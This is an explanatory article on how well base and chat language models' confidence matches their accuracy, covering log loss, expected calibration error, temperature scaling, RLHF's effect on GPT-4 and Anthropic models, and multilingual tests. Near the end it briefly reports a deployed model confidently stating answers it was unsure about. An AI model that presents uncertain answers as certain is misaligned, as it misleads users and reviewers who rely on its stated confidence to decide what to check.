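# Calibration of Base and Chat Language Models on Unfamiliar Tasks, Subjects and Answer Formats

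## Base models, chat models and how calibration is measured

A forecaster is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated weather service gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, can be tested the same way because they attach probabilities to their answers. About 70% of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are correct, so users can tell which answers need a second check.

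A base model only continues text. Further training turns it into a chat model, which answers users, and the two differ in calibration. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found Anthropic's large base models well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Chat models tend to be overconfident, as *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found by comparing six of them with their base models. Much of this evidence comes from well-known exam questions in a standard layout. It is harder to establish how far this loss of calibration extends to unfamiliar tasks, subjects and answer formats, partly because researchers measure calibration in several ways that do not always agree, and partly because outsiders seldom know which texts a model was trained on.

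### From base model to chat model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Token k, with logit z(k), gets probability exp(z(k)) divided by the sum of exp(z(j)) over all tokens j. Next-token training runs the model over trillions of tokens of existing text and adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

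In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes prompting Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush, then ran on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009, much as a badly scraped web page might. It gave the right name but kept going because next-token training rewards likely text, not stopping after an answer.

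Post-training is everything after this stage. It usually starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, in which developers train the model on example requests paired with good responses. An example might pair "Who was US president in 2006?" with a one-sentence reply naming Bush. Lambert explains that the loss function is the same as in next-token training, except that developers mask the request so that the model learns to produce responses and not to predict what users ask. The learning rate is ten to a hundred times smaller than before.

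Preference optimization works on whole responses. A rater sees two replies to the question about 2006, one giving Bush's name and dates of office, the other wandering off to Florida, and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score r. The usual recipe assumes that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability

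σ(r(1) − r(2)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)),

so scores of 2 and 1 imply a 73% chance that the rater picks the first. Training raises the probability that this formula gives to the choices raters actually made. The chat model then generates fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the weights towards the responses with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and adjusts the chat model on the pairs themselves. Many recent recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to, say, a mathematics problem. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the three datasets held 939,000 examples for SFT, 378,000 for DPO and 29,900 for verifiable rewards, according to *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025).

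After all this, the reply to Lambert's prompt is different. The chat model Tülu 3 405B answered that Bush was president in 2006, added the dates of his two terms, and stopped.

A chat model normally receives the question inside a chat template, which marks the start of the user's turn before the question and the start of the assistant's turn after it. The model continues from the second marker. A base model gets plain text, so an ordinary comparison of the two changes both the weights and the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated these effects by running each chat model twice, once with its template and once on the plain text that they gave the base model.

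The line between base and chat models is less clean than the definitions suggest. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model that went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining and then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining", into which the developers deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning. The model is still called "base", although its training included many examples of the question-and-answer format. Developers also differ in how they order the training stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the checkpoints, or saved copies, that developers released after each stage for OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5. Apertus went through reinforcement learning before DPO, OLMo 2 went through it after DPO, and one branch of OLMo 3 skipped SFT. Researchers can use such checkpoints to measure calibration after every stage and see where it changes.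 When only a base and a final version are available, they can measure only the combined effect of the stages in between.

### Calibration and expected calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that most later work uses. A model is perfectly calibrated if

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

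No finite test can check this exactly, since confidence varies continuously and few answers share the same value. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers. A reliability diagram plots the share of right answers against average confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and overconfidence puts points below it. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large dip may reflect only a few questions.

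Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number and weights each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf(b) is their average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 42 are right, and 40 answers with confidence 0.6, of which 24 are right. Accuracy in the first bin is 0.70, which is 0.20 below confidence, and accuracy in the second is 0.60, which equals confidence. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. Because the formula uses absolute gaps, the ECE alone doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. This model is overconfident, because its mean confidence is 0.78 and its overall accuracy is 0.66.

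Researchers often report two other measures alongside ECE. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The 100 answers above score 0.246, barely better than the 0.25 that results from giving every answer a confidence of 0.5. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that calibration error is one component of the Brier score. Another is how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones, so a better Brier score does not by itself show better calibration.

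AUROC measures only that separation, which researchers also call discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. In the example it is 0.55, because more than half the right-wrong pairs are ties and answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right only slightly more often than those with 0.6. Adding the same amount to every confidence would change the ECE but not the AUROC.

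Temperature scaling is meant to correct miscalibration and takes very little compute. It divides all the logits by a single number T before the softmax. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. Guo and colleagues choose the T that gives the highest likelihood to the correct answers on a held-out set of questions. The order of the options stays the same, so the model's chosen answer and its accuracy do not change. The method assumes that the held-out questions and the later ones come from the same distribution, which is false when the later questions come from an unfamiliar domain.

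### How bins and options change the number

A model's ECE depends partly on how its answers are binned. Using more bins gives finer detail, but each bin holds fewer answers, so its measured accuracy is noisier. Bins can either split the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals (equal-width) or hold the same number of answers (equal-count). The choice matters because modern networks are usually very confident. Nixon and colleagues note that one or two equal-width bins at the top of the range typically contribute most of the ECE. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) reviews research showing that equal-count bins have lower bias. Confidence values are even more concentrated when a model writes them out as numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies, which leaves most bins sparse or empty.

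Errors can also cancel inside a bin. Take 50 answers at confidence 0.82 with 46 right, and 50 at 0.88 with 39 right. Each group is off by 0.10, in opposite directions. In a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the measured error is zero. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) shows that for a squared version of ECE, no estimator, with or without bins, is accurate for every possible distribution of data, however large the sample. If the model's confidences cover a range around 0.5, the worst-case error of any estimator, averaged over samples, is at least 0.125. This happens because the gap between confidence and accuracy can vary erratically between neighbouring confidence values. When the gap changes smoothly, estimation is easier, and the paper's own measure, which multiplies the errors of answers next to each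 other in order of confidence, comes close to the true value.

In practice, large differences in ECE remain when the number of bins changes. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) recomputed the ECE of two models on a multilingual exam with 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 bins. Between 10 and 25 bins, the non-English figures changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, and calibration was better in English at every bin count.

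The choice of which answers to score can matter more. Some researchers score only the option the model gives the highest probability, while others score every option. In the earlier example, 100 answers had an ECE of 0.12. If each question had four options and the model spread its remaining probability evenly over the other three, the 60 confident questions would add 180 options at a probability of 0.033, of which 18, or 10%, would be correct. The other 40 questions would add 120 options at 0.133, of which 16, or 13.3%, would be correct, matching the model's probability. The ECE over all 400 options would be 0.06, half the earlier figure, for the same model and questions. Kadavath and colleagues also report that scoring only the top answer gives a larger ECE.

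The conventions vary even among studies that address the same question, including the one by Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, which follows calibration from pretraining through to RLHF:

| Study | Bins for ECE | Answers scored |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 15, equal width | top answer |
| Kadavath and colleagues | 10, equal count | top answer (all options in the charts) |
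| Zhu and colleagues | 10, equal width | top answer |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | 10, equal width | all four options |
| Dai and Wang | 10, equal width | the answer the model wrote |

ECE values in different rows of this table are not directly comparable, so comparisons between a base model and its chat version are safest within a single study, where both were measured the same way.

### Reading confidence from a model

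All these measures require a confidence for each answer. There are three common ways to get one, and the question about 2006 can illustrate each.

- Token probability: "Who was US president in 2006? (A) Al Gore (B) George W. Bush (C) Barack Obama. Answer:" The confidence is the probability that the model gives to the letter B as the next token.
- P(True): "Who was US president in 2006? Proposed answer: George W. Bush. Is this (A) true or (B) false?" The confidence is the probability of the option "true".
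- Verbalized confidence: "Who was US president in 2006? Answer, and give your confidence from 0 to 100." The confidence is the number that the model writes.

Labeling the answer options with letters makes token probability easy to read, because each option is then a single token. Without letters, the probability of a correct answer is split between "Bush", "George W. Bush" and other versions of the name. P(True) avoids this problem because it works for an answer of any length. But it scores each proposed answer separately, so its values for four competing options may not add up to 100%. Both methods require access to the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold. Verbalized confidence requires only the text of the reply, so it has become the usual method for closed models.

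The three numbers can differ for the same answer. A finding that post-training damages token probabilities is therefore only weak evidence about the percentages a chat model writes, and each needs its own test.

### What "out of domain" means

A test is out of domain when it differs from the data that shaped the model or its confidence. It can differ in the task, the subject or the answer format.

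Kadavath and colleagues trained their models on a new task, predicting before they answered a question whether they would get it right. They call this predicted probability P(IK), for "I know". The training questions were all trivia, while the test questions included arithmetic, missing words in stories and Python functions. The underlying model's pretraining data had included plenty of arithmetic and code, so these subjects were new only to the confidence predictor.

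When only the subject changes, the task and answer format stay the same. For example, a developer could fit a temperature on the law questions in MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and then apply it to the chemistry questions. A new answer format keeps the content but changes how the model answers. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", which made calibration worse even though the questions covered the same facts. Many real tests combine the three kinds of change. Going from MMLU to free-response mathematics changes the task, subject and format together, so a rise in ECE can't be attributed to any one of them.

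It is often unclear whether a test is out of domain, because that depends on the training data, which most developers who release a model's weights keep private. Ettinger and colleagues observe that the leading open work on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards builds on models whose training data are private, and that benchmark questions may have leaked into their midtraining data, a problem called contamination. They cite experiments in which meaningless rewards improved scores as much as correct ones, which can happen when a model has already been trained on the test questions.

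Contamination probably makes calibration look better, as well as accuracy. A model that has memorized an answer is both confident and right, so memorized answers raise accuracy in the highest-confidence bins of a reliability diagram above what the model would achieve on new questions. Contamination can also distort the comparison between base and chat models. Test questions in the pretraining data affect both, since the chat model is trained from the base model, whereas test questions in the post-training data help only the chat model and may hide some of its loss of calibration. Anyone can search the training text of fully open models such as Olmo 3 for a test question, but for most other models, describing a question as "out of domain" is an informed guess.

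## Why base models are often calibrated, and where that stops

Developers do not train base models to report confidence, yet the probabilities these models assign to answers are often close to calibrated. The usual explanation starts from the loss function, and it also helps predict where calibration fails.

### Log loss and calibrated probabilities

Next-token training minimizes log loss, which for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.105 when p is 0.9 and 2.303 when p is 0.1, so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

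Take a choice between two tokens, "yes" and "no". Suppose "yes" comes next in a share q of cases that the model cannot tell apart, and the model gives it probability p each time. The expected loss is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and its slope is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p). The slope is negative when p is below q, zero when p equals q and positive when p is above q, so the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the true frequency. If q is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.611 at p = 0.7, 0.693 at p = 0.5, 0.765 at p = 0.9 and 1.389 at p = 0.99. Not every scoring rule works this way. If training simply maximized the probability given to the right token, the expected score here would be 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1, and the model would become certain of an answer that is right only 70% of the time.

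In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to a model's errors across many questions. If a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on 60% of them, lowering its confidence to 60% would cut its average loss on that group by about 0.023. They argue that pretraining should already have captured such "easy wins". Image classifiers usually train on the same loss but are sometimes badly overconfident, which Nakkiran and colleagues attribute to when training stops. Language model developers stop before the loss on held-out text rises, whereas classifier developers care about the error rate and often keep training while the held-out loss gets worse.

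This does not guarantee calibration on a new task. The loss is an average over the training text, so errors on a rare kind of question hardly affect it. If the questions in the example supplied one training token in a million, correcting the model's confidence on them would lower the overall loss by about 0.00000002. On a task unlike anything in the training text, confidence depends entirely on how the model generalizes. Training also fits the model to frequencies in text, which can differ from the truth. If 80% of the passages on some topic repeat a misconception, the loss is lowest when the model gives that misconception a probability of 80%.

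Whole answers are a separate problem because log loss applies to one token at a time. The probability of a 50-token answer is the product of 50 token probabilities. If each is 2% too high, the product is about 2.7 times what it should be.

### Tests with lettered options

When a question has lettered options, the answer is a single token, which is the case the log-loss argument fits best. Kadavath and colleagues tested base models of 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters in this format. They used all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests for language models. They also used MMLU, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), LogiQA (logical reasoning) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). The largest models came close to the diagonal of the reliability diagram on all of them. LogiQA was hard for these models and TruthfulQA is somewhat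 adversarial, so good calibration was not limited to easy questions. Accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated across the BIG-Bench tasks.

Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. It also improved when the prompt contained a few solved examples (few-shot prompting). These examples came from the test set itself, and for BIG-Bench from the same subtask, so the few-shot prompts included the task's format and typical content. Calibration was usually good without examples too, but it depended on the layout and got worse when the model had to write out its chosen option in full.

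Kadavath and colleagues also turned the BIG-Bench questions into true/false items. They paired each question once with its correct answer and once with a randomly chosen wrong option, then asked whether the answer was true. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated over most of the probability range but overconfident near 0 and 1. A user who checks only the doubtful answers would therefore miss some errors among those with probabilities near 0 or 1.

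Zhu and colleagues studied how calibration develops during pretraining. They used Pythia, a family of open base models in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. They tested the models on three tasks. The first was predicting the next token at a random position in held-out text from the Pile, the collection used for training. The second was predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, as a measure of factual memory. The third was MMLU with five examples in the prompt.

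On next-token prediction, models of every size had an ECE below 0.1, and the largest was only slightly better than the smallest. This fits the log-loss argument, since the test matches the training objective. Size made more difference on MMLU, the factual test. All the models scored only slightly above chance, but ECE fell steadily with size because the larger models' confidence moved into a lower and narrower range. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more aware of their own limits. But a model that gave each of the four options 25% would also have an ECE near zero, even if it couldn't distinguish the questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

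Zhu and colleagues then followed the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model through its training. Its ECE on next-token prediction dropped very early, before most of the gains in accuracy, and stayed low. On MMLU, accuracy barely changed while ECE kept falling, but ECE rose at the final checkpoint, after 143,000 steps. They suspect overfitting, but Pythia has no later checkpoints to test this.

Results for more recent base models on MMLU are mostly similar, though size predicts calibration less reliably. Among the six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, ECE ranged from 0.040 for Qwen3 30B to 0.103 for Gemma 3 27B. The larger model was slightly better calibrated in the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 pairs. In the Gemma 3 pair, the 4B model had the lower ECE, at 0.062, even though it answered 49% of questions correctly and the 27B model answered 73%.

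The same six base models were much worse calibrated when asked to write their confidence as a percentage, with ECE between 0.17 and 0.52. The log-loss argument gives no reason to expect better, because pretraining teaches a model which percentage is likely to appear at that point in a text, without training it to match that number to how often it is right.

### Free-form answers grouped by meaning

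Most questions come without lettered options, and a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore ask a model the same question 50 times, sampling each answer from the model's unaltered probabilities, and group the answers by meaning. If 35 of 50 replies to "Who was US president in 2006?" name George W. Bush, the model's confidence in that answer is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where the most common answer has a 70% share, that answer is right 70% of the time.

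Pretraining does not directly optimize these shares, so it is not obvious why they should be calibrated. The paper's explanation begins with a theorem that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of a certain simple kind would lower its log loss. Such an adjustment multiplies the probability of every phrasing of the most common answer by a factor that depends only on the model's confidence, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. For the model that is 70% confident and 60% right, the best factor is about 0.64. This reduces the top answer's weight from 0.70 to 0.45, while the other answers keep their combined 0.30. Rescaling then gives the top answer 0.45 / 0.75, or 60%.

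Nakkiran and colleagues then assume, with only partial theoretical support, that a base model has already made any such adjustment that would have been easy to learn. Whether an adjustment is easy to learn depends on the question. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Bush" less likely as its final answer, it has to change the probabilities from the first token onwards. To change them by the right amount, it needs to estimate how likely it is to end up at each answer. It can usually do this before it starts writing if the question is trivia, but often not if it is a mathematics problem solved step by step, because the result depends on working the model has not yet written. The estimate concerns only the model's own answers, so it can be accurate even when those answers are wrong.

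The theory therefore predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly, but may not be when they write out their reasoning first (chain of thought). Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. About half the configurations used base models. The questions came from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, which cover trivia and facts, and from GSM8K (grade-school math word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition math problems). Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated in nearly every test, including those on mathematics.

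With chain of thought, the same kind of model became underconfident on the mathematics problems. On GSM8K, its most common answer was almost always right but appeared in well under 100% of the samples. Direct answers to the same problems were calibrated, so the subject alone can't explain the underconfidence.

To check the proposed mechanism more directly, the researchers also added a small set of trainable weights to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained them to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the distribution of the model's final answers. Making this prediction required no correct answers. Calibration tended to be good where the prediction was accurate and worse where it was poor, as with chain of thought. The theory predicts this correlation, though the experiment covered only one model family and one dataset.

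Model size had no clear effect on semantic calibration, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. Kadavath and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues had both found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. One possible reason for the difference is that lettered questions also test whether a model can handle the format. Small base models seem to struggle with it, since Pythia scores near chance on MMLU.

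It is uncertain how far these results extend to unfamiliar tasks. Strictly, the theory covers only questions from the model's training distribution. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining text is broad enough for standard benchmarks to count as familiar, and their prompts included five examples in the desired style. They name TruthfulQA as a likely exception because it targets common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on that benchmark, but their prompts listed the correct answer among the options. A model that has to produce its own answer may repeat the misconception in most of its samples.

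### Long texts, harder questions and other languages

Calibration also weakens as a base model's own text gets longer. Researchers measure this with entropy, the average of −ln p over tokens the model generates. If a model is calibrated in this sense, its entropy (its uncertainty while writing) equals its log loss on human text (its error when predicting people's writing). *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) showed that entropy instead rises as generation goes on, both in GPT-2 and in an LSTM, an older type of network.

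Increasing model size has not solved this problem. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested base models from four families, with up to about 70 billion parameters, by having them continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy climbed well above log loss, and the gap widened with length. On articles and stories, a tenfold increase in model size reduced the calibration error by only about 11% (a scaling exponent of roughly −0.05). On code, the same increase reduced it by about half (an exponent of about −0.3).

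Cao and colleagues attribute the drift to rare tokens. During training a model predicts the next token of human text, but during generation it has to continue from its own output. Eventually it produces a token it saw only once or twice in training, and its later predictions become less certain. Prose has a longer tail of rare words than code, and adding more text always brings in new words that occur only once, which would account for the slow improvement on prose. The model becomes underconfident, and its text drifts towards incoherence. This error concerns the spread of possible continuations, not whether a particular claim is true, but it shows that small errors on single tokens can build up into large ones over a passage.

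Models may be less well calibrated on harder questions, even when the answer is one letter. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, measured token probabilities on four multiple-choice sets and found substantially higher expected calibration error on GSM8K and on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, than on MMLU. That finding pools base models with chat and reasoning models, so it is only weak evidence about base models. Müller and colleagues excluded base models from their tests of long scientific answers because these models did not understand the task well enough.

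The clearest recent evidence of a gap in base models' calibration comes from tests in other languages. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tested three base models on GlobalMMLU, which has the same four-option questions in 42 languages. Differences between rows in this selection of their results therefore reflect the language and translation quality. Each cell gives ECE, with accuracy in brackets.

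| Language | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.032 (46%) | 0.022 (58%) | 0.020 (60%) |
| German | 0.044 (37%) | 0.022 (45%) | 0.022 (52%) |
| Arabic | 0.055 (33%) | 0.060 (31%) | 0.025 (45%) |
| Bengali | 0.069 (30%) | 0.070 (28%) | 0.027 (38%) |
| Amharic | 0.071 (27%) | 0.072 (26%) | 0.055 (29%) |

ECE in Amharic is two to three times as high as in English for all three models. Llama's ECE in Arabic and Bengali is close to its English figure, while Mistral's is nearly three times as high in Arabic as in English. Each model answers few questions correctly in the languages where its ECE is high, as one would expect if its training data included little text in those languages. Even so, an ECE of 0.07 is small in absolute terms. Accuracy in Amharic is close to the 25% expected from guessing, but the models assign nearly equal probabilities to the four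 options, so they are not confidently wrong.

Two of the three base models were much worse calibrated on a harder benchmark in the same paper, MMLU-ProX, which covers 29 languages and gives up to ten options per question. Llama 3.1 8B's average ECE was 0.143, compared with 0.023 on GlobalMMLU. Its accuracy fell from 43% to 19%, yet its probabilities became far more concentrated, with average entropy dropping from 1.59 to 0.39. Mistral's ECE rose from 0.041 to 0.150, while Gemma's fell slightly, from 0.051 to 0.040. The two benchmarks differ in their questions, languages and number of options, so we can't tell from Huang and colleagues' figures which of these differences made Llama and Mistral worse.

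## What Anthropic and OpenAI reported after RLHF

Anthropic in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023 each tested how much of a base model's calibration remains after post-training. Outsiders could not run these tests because neither company had released the base models. Both companies measured confidence from token probabilities and found that calibration was clearly worse after post-training.

### One temperature for Anthropic's RLHF policy

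Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied base models, but they also ran what they called a quick experiment on an RLHF model. Anthropic had trained this model to be helpful and harmless, starting from the base models in the same paper. Its calibration looked very poor on reliability diagrams, but dividing its logits by a single temperature, T = 2.5, largely fixed this on three evaluations.

The poor calibration diagrams did not surprise the Anthropic researchers, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. They also pointed to earlier Anthropic work on gender bias, in which RLHF policies had bias scores similar to those of a base model run at a lower temperature.

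An example shows how large a correction T = 2.5 is. Suppose a base model gives four options probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, so the odds of the top option against each of the others are 7 to 1. Dividing logits by T raises these odds to the power 1/T. If RLHF had the same effect as a temperature of 0.4, the odds would become 7 to the power 2.5, or about 130 to 1, and the top option would get 97.7%. Applying T = 2.5 afterwards would restore the original 70%.

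The same value, 2.5, worked on all three evaluations, which matters for unfamiliar tasks. If RLHF sharpens probabilities by a similar amount everywhere, a developer can measure the effect on one set of questions and correct for it on another. Three evaluations are not many, and if the researchers chose 2.5 using those same three, they did not test it on new data. But a single number is unlikely to fit three curves by luck, so the distortion was probably similar across these tasks.

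Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a single temperature can't correct. For example, training might sharpen the model's probabilities more on some kinds of question than on others. Suppose a chemistry question had four options with probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. If training raised the odds between options to the fifth power, the 70% option would rise to 99.98%, and a temperature of 2.5 would bring it down only to 94%.

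Training might also erase the differences between questions. Suppose a calibrated base model is 90% confident on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 60% confident on the other half. If RLHF pushes its confidence to 99% on all of them, any temperature will give both halves the same confidence. A temperature that gives 75% would make the ECE zero, but users could no longer tell which answers were more likely to be correct. Many developers have since added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to their training, so the 2022 result is weak evidence that one temperature would recalibrate a current model.

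### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) includes two reliability diagrams for GPT-4 on a subset of MMLU, one for the base model and one for the post-trained model. The second is labeled "ppo", for proximal policy optimization, the reinforcement learning algorithm OpenAI used. Both diagrams plot the token probabilities of all four answer letters for each question, so they do not show whether percentages that GPT-4 writes in a reply are calibrated.

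The base model's ECE was 0.007 and the post-trained model's was 0.074. OpenAI called the base model "highly calibrated" and wrote in the caption that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

The error grew about tenfold, but from an unusually low starting point. Post-trained GPT-4's error is still within the range of 0.040 to 0.103 that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who also scored all four options, found for open base models on MMLU. The comparison is rough because the questions and prompts differed, but it suggests that GPT-4 was still fairly well calibrated by the standards of open models.

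A fall in accuracy probably does not explain the rise in GPT-4's ECE. OpenAI reported that the base and RLHF versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions in a set of professional and academic exams. On TruthfulQA, accuracy rose considerably after RLHF, although OpenAI had not checked whether its post-training data contained the test questions. If GPT-4 was right about as often as before on the MMLU subset, its ECE rose because its probabilities became more extreme.

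### What OpenAI did not disclose

OpenAI did not identify the MMLU subset, so its size and its mix of the 57 subjects are unclear. Random variation pushes measured ECE above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, especially on a small sample, so a value of 0.007 suggests that the subset was not tiny.

The prompts are also unknown. For its MMLU accuracy score, OpenAI put five solved examples before each question, but it did not say whether it did the same for the calibration test, or whether the post-trained model received the questions inside a chat template. Layout and solved examples both affected calibration in Anthropic's tests of base models, so a difference in prompts could explain part of the gap.

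The technical report omits the training method and how the training data was constructed, but OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* outlines the method. OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning and then used RLHF with PPO. On some prompts, a GPT-4 classifier provided an extra reward by comparing each reply with a written rubric, mainly to teach the model when to refuse.

The "ppo" diagram thus reflects both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning, and no diagram shows the model after SFT alone. Open models can be compared at each stage. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) tracked ECE from pretraining through SFT to DPO and found significant overconfidence after DPO in a version of Llama 3.1 8B. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that SFT favours calibration and PPO degrades it, which is a reason to suspect that the later stage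 harmed GPT-4's calibration as well.

OpenAI's two calibration diagrams cover only the MMLU subset. For translated versions of MMLU in 26 languages, coding problems and dozens of exams, it reported GPT-4's accuracy but not its calibration. Calibration depends on the set of questions, and even the base model would appear badly calibrated on a set containing only questions it had answered confidently and wrongly. GPT-4's calibration got worse on exam questions in a very familiar format, but the loss on unfamiliar tasks could be larger or smaller.

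### What a choice probability means after RLHF

RLHF could have produced the second diagram without making GPT-4 worse at judging its own answers. It rewards good responses, and a model that has to pick one letter does best by always picking the likelier option. Suppose that on some kind of question A is right 75% of the time and B 25%, and the model cannot tell the cases apart. If it always picks A, it is right 75% of the time. If it picks A in 75% of cases and B in the rest, it is right only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. Users would also prefer the model that always picks A.

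Log loss trains a base model to write "A" with a probability that matches how often A comes next. RLHF weakens that match. The probability of writing "A" then describes how the model will act, and it can be near 100% even if the model could still correctly estimate in some other way that A has a 75% chance of being right. On this view, the letter probabilities no longer measure confidence, and plotting them against accuracy will show overconfidence whether or not the model has lost any information.

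The extreme case is easy to calculate. Let a model put 100% on one of four options every time and be right on a share a of the questions. A quarter of all the options then have probability 1, and the gap between confidence and accuracy there is 1 − a. The other three quarters have probability 0, although (1 − a)/3 of them are correct. So

ECE = ¼ × (1 − a) + ¾ × (1 − a)/3 = (1 − a)/2.

GPT-4's accuracy on MMLU was 86.4%, which would give an ECE of 0.068, close to the 0.074 that OpenAI reported for the post-trained model. The match is only suggestive, because the 86.4% is the base model's accuracy on the full benchmark and the accuracy on the subset is unknown. But if the objection is right, the post-trained model's ECE mostly measures how often its preferred answer was wrong.

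If accuracy falls to 50% on an unfamiliar task and the model still puts all its probability on one option, its ECE under the same formula rises to 0.25. Such a model will look worse calibrated on any harder test simply because it makes more mistakes there. A base model avoids this if it spreads its probability more evenly when it is right less often.

GPT-4 did not go quite that far, since its second diagram also has options in the middle of the probability range. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence that the collapse can be partial. If the RLHF policy had been equally certain of every answer, no temperature could have separated the more reliable answers from the doubtful ones. Because T = 2.5 largely restored calibration, the policy's probabilities probably still contained much of the base model's information on a distorted scale. OpenAI did not publish a temperature-adjusted diagram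 for GPT-4, which would have been a simple test of the same idea.

Even if the objection is correct, the loss of calibrated letter probabilities is a practical problem. A developer who sends low-probability answers to a human reviewer needs those probabilities to match how often the answers are correct. Asking the model for a percentage instead may not produce a better estimate. Raters comparing two replies can rarely tell whether "70% sure" was more accurate than "80% sure", so a reward model trained on their choices gives little incentive to get the number right.

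OpenAI noted that GPT-4 still tended to hedge in its replies, and that this caution might lead users to trust it too much because it did not always describe its limitations accurately. The model could therefore sound doubtful in conversation but be overconfident when choosing answer letters on multiple-choice questions.

### Disclosures in 2025 and 2026

More recent system cards describe related problems in finished models. In July 2026 Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer that it was unsure about. As in the objection above, the model's behaviour did not match its uncertainty, but here the mismatch appeared in the text of its replies rather than in letter probabilities.

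Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on factual questions that it had to answer from memory, and recorded correct, incorrect and withheld answers. The model answered more often than the earlier Mythos 5, giving more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If that score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the additional answers were right about half the time. These results reflect how readily the model answers, which a developer could change without changing how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

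OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports significant advances in reducing hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact, compared with OpenAI's previous models. This reduction could come from better knowledge or from declining more questions, with no improvement in calibration.

These results are all for final models, and any comparisons are with earlier final models. Unlike the 2023 diagrams for GPT-4, they don't show whether post-training made calibration better or worse.

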